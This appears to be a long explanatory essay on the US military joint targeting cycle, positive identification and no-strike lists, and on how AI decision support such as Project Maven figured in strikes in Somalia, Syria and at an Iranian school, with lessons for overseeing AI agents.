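# Military Procedures for Lethal Decisions as Models for AI Oversight

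## How armed forces divide up a decision to kill

Targeting is the military term for choosing what to attack and which weapon or other means to use. In the armed forces of the United States and its allies, many people share this work. Intelligence analysts find and describe a possible target. Other staff check whether the law and their orders permit an attack, planners pick a weapon and estimate what else it would destroy, and a commander approves or refuses. A crew carries out the strike, and analysts then study the damage. American officers call this sequence the joint targeting cycle, "joint" because the services run it together under one commander.

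Software now does part of this work, which raises two questions. The first is whether the steps can constrain the AI used inside them, for example whether a later human signature still stops a bad strike when a program has drawn up the list of targets. The second is whether they could serve as models for overseeing AI agents outside war, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies already let these agents write software and run commands on live computer systems, and someone has to decide which of their actions need approval, from whom, and on what evidence. Armed forces have spent decades on a harsher version of that problem and have written down their answers.

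### One strike, six phases

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on joint targeting, gives the fullest public account of the targeting cycle. An earlier Joint Staff slide deck, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), summarizes the cycle as a series of plain questions, from "What is our goal?" to "Are we accomplishing our goal?"

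Suppose an enemy force keeps rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town, across the road from a row of houses. An American-led force is considering whether to bomb the warehouse later in the week.

In phase 1, before anyone has mentioned the warehouse, the commander of the joint force states the operation's objective, which here might be to stop rocket fire on a port. The commander also sets priorities among kinds of target, criteria for identifying them and limits on what forces may do to them, and names anyone who may validate targets or approve the target list in the commander's place. Staff decide how they will measure success.

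Intelligence analysts do most of phase 2, target development. They first work out how rockets get from factory to launcher and which links in that chain matter. Then they turn to the warehouse, asking how soon its loss would slow the firing, how quickly the enemy could rebuild it or move the stock, and how many rockets are elsewhere. If the warehouse looks worth attacking, an analyst opens an electronic target folder for the intelligence, planning data and legal material. Intelligence agencies may vet the facts, and a board validates the target by checking the attack against the commander's aims, the law and the rules of engagement.

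The warehouse begins on a list of nominated entities and moves to a list of candidates. After validation it joins the joint target list, or the restricted target list if conditions apply to attacking it, such as a ban on cluster munitions. A subordinate command then nominates it for attack in a particular period, and staff rank it against the other nominations. Only the resulting prioritised list leads to a strike. The no-strike list is separate because it registers hospitals, schools and other protected places, which are not targets.

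Weapons planners, or "weaponeers", do most of the work in phase 3. They enter the warehouse's size, shape and hardness, the damage they want, and the height and angle of the bomb's delivery into computer models, which calculate how many bombs are needed. An analyst certified in collateral damage estimation (CDE) estimates the likely harm to the houses across the road. If the estimate is too high, a delayed fuze or a different approach heading may lower it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that each estimate holds only for one pairing of weapon and target under particular conditions, and that a minor change can invalidate it. They also prohibit approving a strike, or referring it to a higher rank, on the basis of casualty figures alone.

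In phase 4, the commander accepts, rejects or amends the plan. By then, planners have matched aircraft, bombs and surveillance to the warehouse, and a military lawyer, called the staff judge advocate, has reviewed the choice of target and force in an advisory role. The commander is usually asked to approve the whole ranked list, on which the warehouse may be one line among many. Some strikes need approval from someone more senior, up to the secretary of defense or the president.

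Then the orders go out, and in phase 5 the unit plans its flight. Because days may have passed, staff also recheck earlier decisions, including whether the rockets are still there and whether destroying them still serves the objective. If it becomes apparent that the warehouse is no longer a lawful target, the attackers must cancel or suspend the strike. In phase 6, combat assessment, staff assess what the bombs did to the building, whether they performed as the weaponeers predicted, what harm came to civilians, and whether to strike again.

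Staff often run several phases at once. The arrangement reliably spreads the work among people with different training and different reasons to object, but most of them work from one another's products and never see the warehouse. The weaponeer relies on the analyst's judgment that it holds rockets, and the commander relies on everyone's work. A mistake in phase 2 can therefore pass through three more groups even if each does its own job correctly.

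### The law, and the orders on top of it

Three legal principles apply in every phase. Under the principle of distinction, attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can therefore become a military objective when soldiers occupy it and stop being one when they leave. The United States interprets "military action" broadly, to include whatever sustains the enemy's war effort.

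Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attackers expect the harm to nearby civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The test concerns what they expect before the strike, and the law sets no numerical limit on the civilian harm that a given advantage can justify.

The third principle, precautions in attack, requires attackers to take steps to spare civilians. They must make sure the target is what they think it is, look for ways to reduce the harm, and call off the attack if their information turns out to be wrong. They must also warn civilians before a bombardment, unless the attack depends on surprise.

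Rules of engagement are orders that state when, against whom and with whose approval troops may use force. Because they carry government policy as well as law, they may forbid things that the law allows. They can also differ between allies in the same war. According to the Joint Staff, American aircraft in Afghanistan in 2009 flew under American rules of engagement, while other countries' aircraft flew under different rules. A strike on the same warehouse, with the same houses across the road, could therefore need a different permission depending on which country's jet carried it out.

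### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting covers strikes that staff plan days ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear, or that staff develop, too late for that process, usually within the current 24 hours. (The 2007 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* replaced the older terms "planned" and "immediate" with these.) The label depends on timing, not the kind of target. Rockets in a warehouse will probably be a deliberate target, but if the enemy unexpectedly loads them onto a truck, they become a dynamic one.

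Some cases fall in between. Staff may plan an attack on a launcher in detail without knowing when it will appear, then carry out the plan at short notice. The manual's term for such a launcher is an on-call target.

The military uses a six-step sequence for dynamic targets: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means identifying the target and establishing exactly where it is. Nearly everything that took days in the warehouse case falls within the "target" step, where staff validate the target, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and obtain approval. Planned strikes go through the six steps too, though mostly to confirm earlier decisions.

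The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour at either speed but accept less detail at the faster one. Intelligence on a target is complete enough once it supports the operational and legal requirements for an attack. The Joint Chiefs also accept that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons might go through the whole sequence alone, with a much shorter approval process. This is a large concession, because much of the cycle's protective value comes from the number of separate people who look at a target, and here there may be very few.

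### Where software comes in

Public argument about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. These need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, estimates harm or suggests actions, while a person formally decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, distinguishes the two by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software leads to an attack only if a person believes it and acts on it.

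The same weapon can fall on either side of the definition, depending on its setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at what the system has detected and selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires on its own. A rule that applied to "autonomous weapons" as a class of equipment would therefore not address what matters, which is who has to approve a launch.

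Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase. Decision support spreads much wider. As of mid-2025, Blanchard and Bruun thought its use in setting a campaign's goals was still more aspiration than fact, but they found reports of it nearly everywhere else:

- In target development, software can flag a person whose pattern of daily life resembles that of people already under suspicion.
- For the choice of weapon, an American start-up has advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, that helps pick a munition.
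- During execution, an Israeli system with the name "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place.
- After a strike, AI can help to assess the damage.

Some of the automation predates the current interest in AI. The training programme in the Joint Staff slides of 2009 set aside four hours for the "CDE Wizard", a software tool that helped with collateral damage estimates.

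The commander's approval is not on that list, and formally it remains a human act. But in phase 4 the commander relies on a target list, a choice of weapon and a harm estimate, and software may by then have shaped all three. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag, can then affect several people in a row. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that this makes it hard to maintain that decision support merely assists human judgment. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they conclude that such systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Decision support has nonetheless received much less scrutiny than autonomous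 weapons.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish programs that process intelligence from programs that nominate targets, and argue that a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another. Their example of the first kind is MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir that combines satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data and picks out objects such as vehicles. A program that mistakes a tractor for a launcher makes a different error from one that ranks the wrong man first as a target, and an armed force would have to catch the two errors at different steps of the cycle.

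### Why the public record is mostly American

The United States used to post much of its joint doctrine online, and outsiders could get more through its freedom-of-information law. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, obtained the 2009 slides while seeking records on drone killings. The Defense Department wrote in its covering letter, which the group's lawyer reproduced in court papers (Manes (2010), in *Manes Declaration*), that the military generally treats weapons fired from drones like those fired from other aircraft. The 2018 manual was also released under the same law.

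The British government has published NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), and the French joint doctrine centre (CICDE) has published its own manual, *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), in English. Outsiders rely heavily on journalists and the Israeli army's statements for information about Israel's targeting software.

The American military has become less open about its doctrine. Breaking Defense's *New joint force space doctrine clarifies Space Command's offensive, defensive ops* (2023) reported that the Joint Staff had kept its latest manual on space operations inside the Defense Department, though it was unclassified and every earlier edition had been public. *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's chart of the whole library, shows that by March 2025 readers needed a Defense Department access card to open current joint publications online, and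 that some titles were available only on the secret network. Distribution of the services' joint manual on urgent strikes, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), is also restricted.

The public texts are old. Outsiders can read the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) on no-strike lists and collateral damage, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) refers to a later version, 3160.01E. Details may well have changed in between, but the basic structure has not. In August 2026 the course, which requires a secret-level clearance, still taught the six phases under the names they had in 2018.

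## Identifying and validating a target

The warehouse full of rockets would enter the targeting cycle as a suggestion, which the Joint Staff slides of 2009 word as "Here's a possible target." In the slides, staff then ask whether analysts have fully developed the target, whether the intelligence supports it, whether attacking it would further the commander's objectives, and which objectives those are. If the answers are good enough, the warehouse goes on to the planners who choose the weapon.

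### From suggestion to list

A developed target is described in enough detail that a stranger could find it on a map and check it. For the warehouse, analysts outline the building on an image, distinguish it from neighbouring buildings, record its coordinates and describe what the enemy does in each part of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015) gives a reason for this detail. Protected places sometimes stand inside military bases, and planners who treat a whole base as one target may bomb a clinic inside it.

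During vetting, intelligence agencies check a proposed target's identity, location and function, its importance to the enemy, and which civilian objects are nearby. They also consider what intelligence they would lose by attacking it, since a warehouse with a tapped telephone may be more valuable intact. The agencies then vote on the target and give advice.

During validation, staff assess whether the warehouse should be bombed, which an accurate folder alone doesn't settle. They consider whether it still matters within the enemy's wider system. If the enemy now fires from another stockpile, the warehouse may hold rockets and still not be worth bombing. Staff also consider whether it is a lawful target, based on its nature, location, purpose and use. An ordinary warehouse qualifies mainly by its use, which isn't visible from outside, so the lawyer has to rely on the folder's description,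 even if the analysts have mistaken grain for rockets.

The joint targeting coordination board, a committee that brings together the commander's staff and the services, reviews the results before the target goes to the next stage. The warehouse must then be identified a second time, because the Joint Chiefs call for positive identification during target development and again before the attack.

The two identifications catch different mistakes. The first establishes what the building is, and the second checks whether the building in the crew's sights is the same one and is still used the same way. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which nobody had judged to be a lawful target, because planners mistook it for another building.

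The Joint Staff's 2009 slides open the collateral damage method with a first-person question about positive identification (PID): "Can I PID the object I want to affect?" By 2015 the Joint Chiefs had replaced it with "Has PID of the target been established?" and explained that identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. That analyst only confirms that somebody has identified the target and that somebody has confirmed it is valid, and stops the estimate if either step is missing. These are real barriers, but checking that a step took place is much easier than checking that it was right. The Joint Chiefs also make identification an inherent responsibility of commanders, observers, intelligence analysts and weapons operators alike, so each can easily assume that another has looked harder.

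### How certain is "reasonable certainty"?

The Joint Staff defined positive identification in 2009 as reasonable certainty that an object, defined by its function and location, is a legitimate military target under the law of war and the rules of engagement. Correctly recognising a truck is therefore not enough to identify it as a target, because the analyst must also know what it is for, where it is, and why the law and the rules of engagement permit an attack on it.

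Neither the slides nor the 2015 instruction quantifies "reasonable". The 2015 glossary drops the phrase and defines positive identification by the methods used: visual recognition, electronic signals, friend-or-foe systems and other "physics-based" techniques. Elsewhere, the instruction adds biometric devices. The glossary's techniques are more useful for identifying a tank or a fighter jet, which has a distinctive shape and signature, than a man in ordinary clothes. Each combatant command, the headquarters for a region or function, sets its own requirements, so the standard can vary between wars.

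American policy has sometimes been stricter. Until 2017, strikes in Somalia required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news site's summary of an investigation by The Intercept. The Trump administration then loosened the rules. In 2018, under the looser rules, an American task force in Somalia killed a woman and a child after mistaking them for an adult man, The Intercept (2023) reported.

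The missing number matters because a standard that seems strict for one strike can permit many errors once software helps staff to find targets faster. American forces hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, the journalist Katrina Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. If reasonable certainty meant 90 percent, and every identification only just reached it, about a hundred of those targets would have been mistakes. At 99 percent, about ten would have been. Most identifications are presumably much more certain than the minimum.

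In a footnote to the question about identification in their manual on estimating harm to bystanders, the Joint Chiefs write that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification." They cite operational feedback but give no figures. The estimate for the warehouse covers the row of houses across the road. If the building is really a shelter for displaced families, and staff have listed it as purely military, the estimate leaves out the people inside. Even a perfect estimate of the harm to the houses would not protect them, and a more accurate bomb would be more likely to kill them.

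Misidentification can also arise from correct information. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a study based on thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, describes a pilot who had information about a threat but mistakenly linked it to a place where there were civilians and friendly troops, and attacked. The study treats such errors as problems for AI to solve. That hope is reasonable, because software that detected a mismatch between a report and a set of coordinates would be a useful check. Armed forces, however, have mostly talked about AI at this step as a way to find more targets.

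### What Project Maven does

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known attempt to bring AI into targeting, has two main parts. The first is computer vision. Contractors trained algorithms on large amounts of drone video and other imagery, and the military uses them to pick out objects such as people and vehicles in incoming footage. The second is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which combines drone, satellite and radar feeds with text reports in a single display. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the conflict monitor Airwars, describes the programme's aim as speeding up targeting by detecting threats, analysing people's patterns of life and tracking targets. Google was the first big technology partner, but left in 2018 after protests.

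Computer vision detects objects before positive identification begins. A box around a truck on a screen means there is probably a truck, but an analyst must still determine whose it is, what it carries and whether anyone may attack it. The Smart System supports more of this process because it shows the detection alongside the radar track, intercepted message and earlier sightings that an analyst would use to answer those questions. According to Manson, it now includes large language models, among them Anthropic's Claude, and American forces are using it in combat on an unprecedented scale.

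Maven's first-generation vision models performed poorly. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, which drew on Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that their detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. These figures describe models from years ago and don't distinguish missed objects from false detections. That distinction matters a great deal at this step, because a false detection may lead the military to open a file on a farmer, whereas missing a truck makes it lose a target.

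Even a good detector can produce mostly false leads if real targets are rare. If a road carries a thousand vehicles and ten are the enemy's, a program that flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the rest will flag about 59 vehicles, about 50 of them civilian. Someone who heard that the program "finds 90 percent of enemy vehicles" might assume each alert is 90 percent likely to be correct, when the true figure is about 15 percent. Confirming that a flagged vehicle is the enemy's therefore requires other evidence.

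### Somalia before and after Maven

Manson reports that Maven's computer vision reached Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle airbase. Airwars already had records of alleged American strikes there going back to 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven with the two years after. The counts come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the deaths per strike in the last row are calculated from them.

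| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so deaths reflect deadlier strikes. AI may have helped the military to strike more often, and it may separately have made the average strike deadlier.

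It can't establish either. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and relaxed the near-certainty rule. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both numbers without AI. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that isolating AI's role in a large enough sample is nearly impossible because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Its narrower claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is sound, but the same data can't rule out that the toll would have been higher without Maven.

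The counts are uncertain too. In The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), Airwars put civilian deaths since 2007 at 71 to 139. The minimums in the newer comparison total 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars must have since revised its records upward. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* calls the data an important source but warns that so many forces operate in Somalia that outsiders may attribute another force's strike to the United States.

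The military's own figures were very different. In 2020 its Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) reported that the command had answered such allegations by arguing that they benefit the insurgent group al-Shabaab, which it said circulates doctored footage and pressures local people into making false claims. The command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. Shabibi's investigation includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir told him that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes do not address the Somalia figures.

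Somalia was also a testing ground for Maven, whose developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the programme's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the wars that got more attention. A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The military could make that comparison from its own records. Outsiders are even less able to make it now, because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

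### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was on the compound. Three men were driving home nearby after work at an olive press. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation, Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand. Maven's part in the raid became public only with Manson's book in 2026.

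The military found no weapons but has maintained that the men were combatants because they did not stop the van, according to NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020). NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the military's internal assessment of the incident. According to that assessment, troops had fired two volleys near a village on the van's route to keep civilians indoors. At 11:26 p.m. they saw the van approach a junction where American forces had just been fighting, then turn towards the compound. Ground troops stood about 344 metres ahead. The military concluded in the assessment that the men posed a threat because they had ignored warning fire. Barakat told NPR that he and his friends had seen no warning fire, and NPR concluded from its own analysis that the shots gave little warning.

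In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told NPR that a second review would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. The Pentagon never released the results, according to Shabibi.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error came afterwards, when soldiers under pressure judged it a threat from a few hundred metres of driving in the dark. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the American military, told NPR that over twenty years many civilians had died because troops "falsely viewed" them as a threat, as Truthout's *Secret Document Reveals US Covered Up Evidence of Civilian Deaths* recounts. People made that mistake long before Maven. The software changed how many vehicles came to a commander's attention, but added no information about who was inside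 them. Nothing public shows how the alert appeared on the screen, or whether the commander gave it extra weight because a machine had raised it.

### Verification begins with the design

If the people who act on an alert have so little time, the law may have to cover decisions made before the alert. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it is probably still bound by the rule as customary law. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that this duty covers every stage at which a civilian could wrongly become a target, including choices made before an operator sees a recommendation.

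He argues from the purpose of the rule. Staff might carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, then order the pilots to fly too high to tell it from the civilian factories around it. If the duty ended with the first decision, the careless second one would be lawful and would cancel the protection. The same reasoning applies to an AI system. A military can choose a poor method of sorting people into targets and civilians, or have the method look for the wrong signs, and either choice can get a civilian killed even if everyone acts properly later.

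Wolf distinguishes the facts that make someone a lawful target from the signs that software uses in their place, which Wolf calls proxy features. Carrying ammunition for an armed group may make a person targetable. A program may treat frequent phone changes as a sign of membership in the group, although changing phones does not itself make anyone targetable. A uniform is a strong proxy feature, but fighters who hide among civilians leave only weak ones, which a program has to combine.

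Someone then has to set a threshold for how many signs a person must show to be selected as a target. In one of Wolf's invented examples, 99 percent of people who show every sign are genuine targets, but only half of all genuine targets show every sign. If the military lowers the threshold to 90 percent of the signs, it catches more fighters but also wrongly selects more civilians. Whoever changes the threshold decides how much uncertainty "reasonable certainty" allows, possibly months before any strike and without looking at a target folder.

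The duty thus produces a list of things to do before deployment:

- measure how many of the people or objects that the system selects are not lawful targets;
- compare it with slower methods that rely on people;
- look for skewed training data, such as examples in which nearly all the fighters belong to one ethnic group;
- justify the threshold.

The weak point is the word "feasible". Wolf reads it as a balance between the civilians a precaution would save and its military disadvantages, including delay and missed targets. A commander who values speed highly can therefore conclude that many precautions aren't feasible. But the commander can't strike that balance honestly without first measuring the error rate.

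Israel's Lavender system reportedly scored Gaza's residents as suspected militants. Israel has answered reports about Lavender and its other software by pointing to the wider process, in which it says people verify targets as they would without AI. That is a good answer if the later checks use independent evidence. Wolf distinguishes between two ways to review a proposed target. A reviewer might look over the program's data and ask whether the result seems plausible, which automation bias makes unreliable, or test the proposal against a feature that the program has not used. The second check is much better, provided that the feature actually separates fighters from civilians.

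### When one system supplies both the target and the evidence

At this step, staff can check quite a lot about an AI system without understanding how the model works internally. Vetting agencies can ask for its error rate in the terrain where the military now uses it, since Maven's early models did badly in unfamiliar places. They can also ask which sensor each claim in the target folder came from and how old the claim is. Validation staff can refuse a nomination supported only by a score, because whether something is a lawful target depends on its use or function, not its score.

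Identification and validation both depend on evidence from outside the system. Suppose that vetting and the final identification would each miss one wrong target in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one wrong target in a hundred gets past both. But if both groups are looking at the same display, where a truck is mislabeled, the second may miss nearly everything the first missed. Close to one wrong target in ten could then get past both, and the folder would still record two identifications, just as it would if the mistakes were unrelated.

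A fused display makes it hard to notice when pieces of evidence are not independent. Suppose Maven's vision software flags the suspected rocket warehouse because trucks keep stopping there. The Smart System shows the stops next to an intercepted message and a pattern-of-life chart, and the analyst sees three reasons to believe the warehouse holds rockets. If the software drew the chart from the same truck detections, there are only two. If it also picked out the message because the warehouse was already under suspicion, there may be little more than one. To find out, the vetting agencies would have to separate the material again, which the system is marketed as making unnecessary.

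A workable rule would require at least one piece of evidence for each target to come from a source that the system proposing the target did not collect, select or interpret. For the warehouse, that might be an informant, or an analyst who studies raw images without the software's labels. The rule would slow targeting and would be hardest to follow for fleeting targets like the van at Barisha. It would also need records that the American military may not keep. After air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer publicly credited Maven's computer vision with helping to identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) reports that Central Command, when asked about the use of AI, said it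 "did not know".

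## No-strike lists and the databases behind them

After the warehouse full of rockets passes vetting and validation, staff still have to check it against the no-strike list. Forces may not attack the protected places on this list unless someone formally changes their status or an exception applies.

American forces bombed an embassy in 1999, a hospital in 2015 and a school in 2026, all types of building that the no-strike list is meant to protect. Yet checking the list looks like the easiest step in the targeting cycle to automate. Any mapping program can check whether coordinates fall on a registered hospital, while validation requires judgment about the enemy's whole supply system.

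### How a site gets onto the list, and off it

The American list has two categories. Category I holds the most sensitive places, including hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and the premises of aid organisations. Category II holds more ordinary civilian places, such as housing, markets and public utilities. No agency can register every house in a country, and the law protects houses equally whether or not they are listed, so a building's absence from the list is no evidence that it is a lawful target.

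The Joint Chiefs of Staff make each regional commander responsible for the region's no-strike list, and advise the commander to appoint a single no-strike coordinator to manage it. The duty extends to countries for which the command has only war plans, so much of the list should exist before a war begins. Intelligence agencies and the services' targeting centres nominate sites, reporting what each place is, where it is and its outline on an image. The command verifies the entries and consults other agencies. After the commander approves the list, the command sends it to the units that plan and carry out strikes.

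During target development, staff compare the no-strike list with the target list so that no building is on both. Shortly before an attack, they check the target against the latest version of the no-strike list, because someone may have added a clinic since the planners last looked.

A listed place can lose its protection, as a school does if fighters occupy it. Normally only the combatant commander, or someone the commander has designated, may then change its status, so an analyst cannot delete the entry, however sure they feel. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Even if that was true of some schools, the procedure calls for a separate decision about each school, based on evidence about that school.

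The rule makes protection hard to remove, but adding protection depends much more on somebody noticing that it is needed. If a barracks becomes a school, it is still listed as a barracks until an analyst sees the change and records it in the right system.

The Joint Chiefs require no-strike lists to be in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which they treat as the authoritative national record of protected sites. It is also the military's official database for developing targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees it, and one of the agency's divisions is responsible for the data on schools, embassies and religious sites. When staff compare the target list with the no-strike list, they are therefore largely comparing two sets of entries in the same database. This will catch a building that analysts have entered twice, once as a barracks and once as a school, but it will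 miss a school they have entered only as a barracks.

### The school at Minab

American and Israeli air strikes began across Iran at 9.45 am on 28 February 2026. An hour later, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, according to the provincial governor (cited in Amnesty International, 2026). Bloomberg published investigations of the strike in June and September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the second, which reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles had struck the school and its grounds.

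The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers near the building had gone and that the school had three public entrances. A sports field was visible on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The school could also be identified online, because it had a website with photographs of its pupils, according to a Reuters visual investigation published by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

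In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The article is based on Bloomberg's June investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also ran. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry. In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target." The DIA's data still labelled the school building a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command, which ran the campaign.

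MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system, MARS, but is years behind schedule. By 2020, Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The age of the imagery explains less of the error than it might seem to. According to the Times, the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. The fence, playground and painted walls were visible by then, and an analyst working that year saw them. If the date is right, the targeting staff had pictures of a school but relied on a label that read "military".

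Brumfiel and Hurt (2026) found in *Satellite imagery shows strike that destroyed Iranian school was more extensive* that a nearby health clinic was also hit. The clinic's case is different because the walls separating it from its neighbours went up only in 2022, according to the Washington Post analysis that the Inquirer carried, so a picture from 2019 would have misled a careful reader.

Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that targeting staff commonly rely on outdated imagery. He still called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards, because other checks should make up for old images. The Oman Observer's version of the Times story, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, describes one such check, in which intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with newer material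 from the government's mapping agency. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, so its entries were especially likely to need updating.

*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) recounts that three people told CNN senior officials had also received general warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that officials cited "expediency". Vetting is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it isn't publicly known whether Central Command asked for it.

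The no-strike list itself may have been out of date. A former Pentagon official said that people inside knew it was and that updates had stopped, according to Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026). It is also unknown whether the school had an entry. If it was entered correctly, comparing the two lists should have shown a conflict, so either nobody compared them or the entry was missing or in the wrong place. A missing entry seems most likely, given how the target database described the building.

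Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have spoken to more than one news organisation. But the accounts agree on the central point, that the record was wrong and someone in the system had known this for years.

### The check that nobody owned

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed.

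Palantir may well be right about what it had agreed to supply. If so, the episode is more worrying, because the staff were relying on a check that the supplier did not think it was providing. A command could have discovered this in an afternoon of peacetime testing by entering a record it knew was out of date and seeing whether anything flagged it.

Sources disagree about how much AI is to blame. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI outright, but the findings beneath it list overreliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-protection staff. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported the opposite view, from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The two accounts can be reconciled. No public account describes a program inventing the target, since the false label was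 older than the software, but Maven reduced the time available to catch the error. On the first day, American forces hit a target about every minute and a half. Staff condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes, and people working at that pace have a strong reason to hope that the software is checking the file.

### What the Pentagon has not said

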